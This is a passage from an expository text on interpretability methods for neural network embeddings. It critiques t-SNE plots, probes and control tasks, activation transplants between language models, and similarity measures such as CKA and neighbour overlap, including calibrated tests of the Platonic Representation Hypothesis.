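In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) examined what can be concluded when a t-SNE plot shows no clusters, whereas the studies above all began with clusters that matched something. They extracted sentence embeddings from BERT and GPT-2 and trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to classify the sentences, for example as simple or complex. They then compared the network's accuracy with t-SNE plots of the same embeddings.

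Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that analysts should train a probe before looking for clusters with t-SNE. They reason that if the classes form clear clusters, a suitable classifier will be accurate, and that if a classifier is accurate for reasons other than superficial features of the text, the embeddings contain the property. However, a classifier can be accurate without clear clusters, and embeddings can contain a property even if a classifier is inaccurate. In their own tests, a probe could separate some classes although the plots showed no clusters.

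Classes that form clusters are not always linearly separable, although Bhattacharya and colleagues state that they are. If one class forms a compact group and another forms a ring around it, no straight line separates them, so an analyst would need a nonlinear classifier. Clusters are also evidence of separable classes only if they match those classes. One plot by Bhattacharya and colleagues showed two clear clusters that had nothing to do with the labels.

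Choosing which points to plot can also make classes look separated. Bhattacharya and colleagues demonstrated this with ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. They picked the two most distant sentences from opposite classes, then kept only half of the data, favouring sentences close to the chosen one from their own class and far from the other. This procedure should make even meaningless labels look separated, because it takes each class from a different region of the space. A plot of selected examples is therefore poor evidence of separation unless the analyst chose them without using the labels.

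The most useful control was a classifier that used TF-IDF instead of the embeddings. TF-IDF represents a sentence by its word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection. On the ambiguity task, a probe on the CLS vector from BERT's first layer had an accuracy of 58%, while the TF-IDF classifier reached 66%. Although 58% is above the 50% expected from guessing, it does not show that BERT encodes ambiguity. The TF-IDF classifier could identify many unambiguous captions from words such as "man" and "woman", so even a higher probe accuracy could have come from the vocabulary.

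The probe consistently did better than TF-IDF on sentence complexity, which is stronger evidence. But the complex English sentences averaged 24.84 words and the simple ones 13.95, and Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that length alone could account for the result. A baseline only rules out the superficial features it can use, so this task also needs a sentence-length baseline.

### What a probe can learn by itself

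A probe is a better test than a plot, but its accuracy reflects both the embeddings and what the probe learns during training. The classifier that Bhattacharya and colleagues used has about 77,000 parameters, while their ambiguity data contained 922 sentences. Even a linear probe on 768-dimensional embeddings can fit any labelling of 769 points in general position, including a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore weak evidence of what the embeddings encode, so analysts test probes on held-out examples.

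Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't rule out memorisation when the same words appear in the training and test sets. A flexible probe can identify a word from its embedding, memorise the part of speech that word usually has, and apply that label in new sentences. Some of its test accuracy then comes from memorised labels rather than from part-of-speech information in the embeddings.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. The control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Dalvi and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to evaluate probes carefully.

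| Probe (invented figures) | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 60% | 33 points |
| Flexible | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The flexible probe is more accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the embeddings because it can learn arbitrary labels almost as well. The small difference between its accuracy on real and arbitrary labels shows only that this probe is a poor test for the feature, which may still be present. A control task measures how much the probe can memorise, which a TF-IDF baseline can't do because it only tests whether the text alone is enough to predict the label.

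Clustering partly shares this problem, because analysts who give each cluster its most common label also learn something from the labels. If each cluster consisted of all the uses of one word, the clusters would match the random labels of a control task perfectly. This is less of a risk for the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues studied, which averaged about 210 words in context. No word could occur more than ten times, so a cluster of average size contained at least 21 different words.

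Probes can also miss information that is present. In one grammatical test, Bhattacharya and colleagues saw the accuracy of the CLS probe drop suddenly at BERT's fifth layer. The vectors at that layer were unusually short, which may have made the classifier harder to train. Standardising the embeddings might have restored the accuracy, so the drop alone does not show that the network had lost the information.

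### Cosine similarity and correct answers

How well a similarity measure works can depend on whether the analyst treats high or low values as evidence of the property being tested. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested whether changes in a language model's embeddings predict if its answer will be correct. As the model wrote out its solution, they measured the Euclidean distance between the vectors of successive tokens at each layer, then averaged it over tokens and layers. They repeated the test with cosine similarity instead.

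They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless measure scores 0.5. The next table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last column is 1 minus the cosine score, which is the AUROC after reversing the sign of the cosine measure.

| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity, sign reversed |
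|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Furuya and Tanimura conclude that cosine similarity is competitive on Qwen2.5-Math and Llama but much weaker on the Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason at length, and that the signal lies mainly in the size of the changes rather than their direction. But distance is high when successive vectors differ, and cosine similarity is high when they are alike, so their AUROCs should fall on opposite sides of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.19 means that correct solutions usually have the lower cosine similarity. With the sign reversed, cosine similarity predicts correctness on GSM8K about as well as distance does.

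Distance has a small advantage on some other tasks. On the harder maths problems of MATH-500, it scored 0.67 to 0.72 in the three Qwen3 models, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for reversed cosine. The size of the changes may add some information there, but much less than it appeared to in the original comparison.

The larger difference is between models. On GSM8K, correct solutions had bigger changes between tokens than incorrect ones in Qwen3, but smaller changes in Qwen2.5-Math and Llama. Without labelled answers, an analyst would not know whether a high or low value of either measure indicates a correct solution in a new model.

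Counting the tokens in a solution and predicting that shorter ones are correct also worked well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83 on GSM8K for the Qwen3 models. Furuya and Tanimura's main measure, which gives more weight to the layers that change a token's vector most, scored 0.81 to 0.84, little better than counting tokens. To check whether the measure merely reflects length, they compared solutions of similar length from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and it still predicted correctness.

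### Transplanting activations between models

Only an intervention can show that a network uses a feature. Researchers can delete the feature, as in the experiments on outlier dimensions. They can also replace an activation with one from a run on another input and check whether the output moves towards the output for that input.

Suppose a layer gives cats the embedding (10, 1) and dogs (−10, −1), and the rest of the network outputs "cat" whenever the second coordinate is positive. Clustering separates the animals mainly by the first coordinate, and a probe that uses only this coordinate is perfectly accurate. But if we replace the first coordinate of a cat's embedding with a dog's, giving (−10, 1), the network still outputs "cat". Replacing the second coordinate instead gives (10, −1), and the output changes to "dog".

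If researchers replace the activations of every token at one layer with those from another input, and all later computation depends only on that layer, the network produces the output for that other input. This result gives no evidence about any particular feature. Transplanting the activations of one token or along one direction is more informative, provided that a comparable transplant of unrelated content does not have the same effect.

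The August 2026 study *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* carried out such transplants between different models. It first trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer vector for a question into another model's vector for the same question. For three pairs of text-generating models, the converted vector was closest to the correct vector, out of those for 20 new questions, in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

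The study then inserted the converted vector into the second model as that model processed the prompt "Answer:" and let it generate 25 tokens. To score the result, the study averaged the vectors of the generated text and checked whether the original question was the closest of the 20 to that average. As a control, it inserted the vector of an unrelated question.

| Source and target model | Nearest question correct before insertion | Correct after generation | Correct with the control vector |
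|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Similar success at matching vectors therefore did not predict success at changing the output. One possible reason is that finding the nearest of 20 questions requires only a rough match, which the most prominent directions can provide, while the target model may also depend on low-variance directions that the conversion reproduced poorly. The study itself suggests several other explanations, including the choice of layer and the reduced numerical precision of Mistral-7B.

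The positive result for Phi-3-mini is also tentative. It rests on 7 successes in 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The trials used ten questions with three random seeds each, so they were not fully independent. If the seven successes came from only three questions, treating each question as one observation would raise the uncorrected p-value from 0.016 to 0.25. The generated text usually did not answer the original question, so the transplant passed on at most something about the general topic. For example, when given the vector for a question about the square of 9, the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

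The study had to leave the first token out of its averages, and this token also caused problems in early transplant trials. Replacing its vector disrupted attention for the rest of the text, so the study inserted the transplanted vector at the last token of the prompt instead. This fits the finding that networks depend on massive activations that carry almost no information about the input. A damaged output after an intervention therefore does not by itself show which information the network was using.

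## Comparisons between networks and the baselines they need

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence, which is why the transplant study had to train a converter. Suppose two networks are identical except that the first two neurons of a layer have swapped places. An input with the embedding (1, 0) in one network has the embedding (0, 1) in the other. The cosine of these vectors is 0, although the networks perform the same calculation. If the layers have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

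Researchers therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. If both networks place a photograph of a terrier near the same other photographs, they represent it similarly, even if their coordinates differ.

### Neighbour overlap and CKA

Neighbour overlap, also known as mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the average share of neighbours that an input has in common in the two networks:

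overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|/k

Here n is the number of inputs, Nᵢ is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in one network, and Mᵢ is the corresponding set in the other. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, their order within the set, and all inputs outside it.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the dot products between all pairs of inputs. If X and Y contain one embedding per row, then

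K = HXXᵀH, L = HYYᵀH

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The matrix H subtracts the average embedding, so CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products of centered embeddings. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when a layer's embeddings are all shifted by the same vector, rotated or uniformly scaled, or when its neurons are reordered.

CKA gives far more weight to high-variance features than to low-variance ones. Suppose two networks share a feature with a variance of 10, and each also has a feature of its own with a variance of 1. If all three features are independent, CKA is (10 × 10)/(10² + 1²), or 0.99, even though half of each network's features are missing from the other.

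CKA and neighbour overlap can also differ greatly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching all distances while preserving their order can change CKA but not neighbour overlap. In the earlier t-SNE example, we added 100 to every squared distance in a data set with two clusters. With 100 points per cluster, the CKA between the original and altered data is 0.32. The neighbour overlap is 1 if we break ties the same way in both, so it does not reflect the loss of separation, which the t-SNE map also failed to show.

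### Outliers, duplicated features and noise

Analysts sometimes use CKA to correct for problems with cosine similarity, as Mitra and Kumar did in the dispute over pivot programming languages, but CKA also has weaknesses. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Davari and colleagues reduced the CKA of two identical sets of embeddings almost to zero by moving a single point, while the classes remained just as separable. They could also set CKA to chosen values with almost no change in what the network did.

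A distant point has this effect because its dot product with itself dominates the table. If 1,000 embeddings vary equally in ten directions and we move one of them very far away, the CKA between the changed set and the original approaches √10/1,000, or about 0.003. Neighbour overlap typically falls by only about 0.002. If both networks have an extreme outlier at the same input, CKA approaches 1, whatever the other 999 embeddings look like. A comparison of token vectors from two language models could go wrong this way if it includes first tokens with massive activations.

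Harmless changes to a layer's neurons can also lower CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features alone can make CKA approach zero between networks with the same function. For example, if a layer has 100 independent features of equal variance and we copy one of them into 1,000 extra neurons, its CKA with the original layer is 0.11, even though the next layer can ignore the copies. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar effect for strong noise that is irrelevant to the task. With a ten-dimensional representation and 1,000 inputs, such noise can lower CKA to roughly 0.1.

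Different versions of CKA give different values for the same data, according to *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024). An analyst should therefore compare CKA values only if they come from the same version.

### Why unrelated networks can score high

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two biases that make large networks look more alike than they are. One comes from width. If a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs, random embeddings are almost perpendicular. Each network's table of dot products between embeddings then has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the two tables look alike even when the networks have nothing in common. For random embeddings of n inputs, with d independent dimensions in both networks, CKA is about d/(n + d). The next table uses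 1,024 inputs.

| Width of both layers | CKA of unrelated embeddings | Neighbour overlap with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. Trained embeddings usually vary in fewer directions than they have neurons, so their CKA baseline tends to be lower than in the table. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version of CKA that corrects this bias.

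Searching through layers introduces the other bias. Analysts rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently and followed a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but deeper networks still tend to get a higher maximum because they have more pairs to compare.

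Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with a null baseline, which they obtain by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers. In a comparison of images and captions, each image now has a random caption.
3. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling and scoring, for example 200 times.
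5. Sort the 200 shuffled maxima together with the original one. At a significance level of 5%, the threshold τ is the 191st of these 201 values.
6. Report (original − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original does not exceed τ.

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of large models scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.25, so most of the apparent increase disappears. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation.

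The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same videos, the shuffle has to preserve the groups. A positive calibrated score shows only that the networks have more in common than chance would produce. Two untrained networks could also get a positive score, because similar photographs produce similar activations even with random weights. An analyst who wants to attribute the similarity to training also needs a baseline from untrained networks.

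### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of their evidence was that better language models had representations of captions that were more similar to vision models' representations of the matching images.

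Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison on 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

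Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the trend in global measures came from width and depth, while agreement about near neighbours is real. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. The remaining correlation is moderate, at 0.45. They present their result as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation.

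*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two distinctions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. The share of links shared by two networks' trees also rose with capability after calibration. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

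Some of this correlation is automatic, because the tree includes every point's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree is therefore only partly a global measure, and You and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of global structure may behave differently.

Their test of distances is more informative. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/t), where D₁ and D₂ are its normalised distances in the two networks. The tolerance t sets how much a mismatch lowers the score.

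| Tolerance t | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The weights can only lower the raw scores, so some decline was inevitable. But for both measures, scores also rose less steeply with capability as the test became stricter. This supports the idea that the main contrast is between relations and distances, rather than between local and global structure. The retained shares suggest that the distances typically differed by roughly 10–20%, which can be substantial in high-dimensional data, where most distances are similar.

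### How near the neighbours are

The size of the data set determines what neighbour overlap measures. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024 items, and in a set that small the nearest image to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours at 10 and searched larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models from the same modality still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the drop. When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

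Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models under CKA, but only 51–58% under representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here compared the rank order of all distances. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, which explains its high scores. However, RSA within individual classes reached 77–85%, so the models must share some of the finer structure too. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words.

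They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, neighbour overlap with a vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Scores on GSM8K maths problems showed no significant correlation. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept.

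On data with good captions, Herbst and colleagues also found an overlap of just above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same modality. CLIP's image and text encoders, which learned to match images with captions, overlapped less than the separately trained models. Training on matched pairs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high overlap.

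*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if both modalities depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. Ordinary captions leave out much of what an image shows, so real data can only approximate these conditions. In the paper's experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times larger did.

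### Same function, different geometry

A high or low similarity score does not directly show whether two networks do the same thing. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks that compute W₂W₁x, where h = W₁x is the hidden embedding. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ preserves the output, because the second layer cancels Q, but it can greatly change the distances between hidden embeddings. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the network's function but leaves its hidden embeddings exactly the same.

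The researchers used this freedom to arrange a linear network's embeddings in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output. They then trained a nonlinear network on handwritten digits and altered it until its embeddings of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Training may limit how much the geometry varies in practice. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least affected by random noise in their weights all have the same geometry up to a rotation, and that this geometry reflects the task. Linear networks can perform well on new data or be robust to noisy inputs without having this geometry. Similar geometry may therefore indicate similar function if training favours weights that are robust to noise, but an analyst can't assume that it does.

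In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, but the two papers define both terms differently. Braun and colleagues compare distances or dot products between embeddings, and by function they mean the network's output. Almudévar and Ortega call two layers representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar if they contain the same information about a task. In their practical version of representational similarity, the analyst chooses a family of maps, and each layer must be recoverable from the other by a map in that family.

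| Change to the network | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega, allowing any linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Q changes the hidden embeddings and the next layer compensates | Same function, different geometry | Similar in both senses |
| Only the output weights change | Same geometry, different function | Similar in both senses |

In the second case, Almudévar and Ortega count the layers as functionally similar because a new output layer could perform either task from either set of embeddings. Their guarantee therefore covers the information available in a layer but not how the network uses it.

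The guarantee also requires perfect similarity. If a linear map recovers 95% of a layer's variance, the missing 5% could be the entire hard feature in Lampinen's network. Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, none of them transformers. They found that functional similarity became almost certain as recovery approached 100%, but was also common when recovery was poor. CKA closely tracked one version of their recovery score in multilayer perceptrons, but the guarantee does not apply to CKA.

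### Matched scores with different neurons

Neuroscientists use RSA and CKA to judge whether an artificial network works like a region of the brain. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case designed to make this inference fail. The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some an extra objective that grouped the neurons into specialists for particular digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. The first three rows of the table show their similarity to ordinary networks, averaged over 20 seeds.

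| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA and CKA missed the reorganisation because they depend only on relations between inputs. Rotating a layer's embeddings can turn specialised neurons into mixed ones without changing any distance between the embeddings. This difference doesn't matter if an analyst only wants to know which inputs a layer treats alike, but it does matter for claims about what individual neurons do. The reorganised networks also behaved slightly differently, with a small but statistically significant difference in accuracy on blurred digits.

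Bertram and colleagues found that small samples of neurons from the mouse visual system gave RSA and CKA scores close to those of the full recordings. A nearest-neighbour classifier was sometimes more sensitive to which neurons were sampled. In one set of recordings, its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the sampled neurons came from a few groups with similar responses instead of the whole range.

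### What carries over to another network

Claims about neighbours in a single network are more likely to hold in other networks than claims about distances. If a layer places terriers among other dogs, a second network trained on similar images will probably do so too. A finding that terriers lie twice as far from cats as from hounds is much less likely to hold in the second network.

Even claims about neighbours need a stated scale. With an overlap of 0.5, two networks of the same modality share only about half of each input's ten nearest neighbours, so a claim about broad categories is safer than one about particular images. Neighbours also depend on which features are prominent. Clusters also depend on distances, which may be one reason they can differ between seeds.

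The choice of inputs also affects how similar two networks appear. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective, more than architecture or size, determined whether similarities between models stayed consistent across data sets. An analyst can test a claim about neighbours by calculating the neighbour overlap between several training runs, using both a small fixed number of neighbours k and a k equal to 1% of the data, and then repeating the comparison on a second data set.
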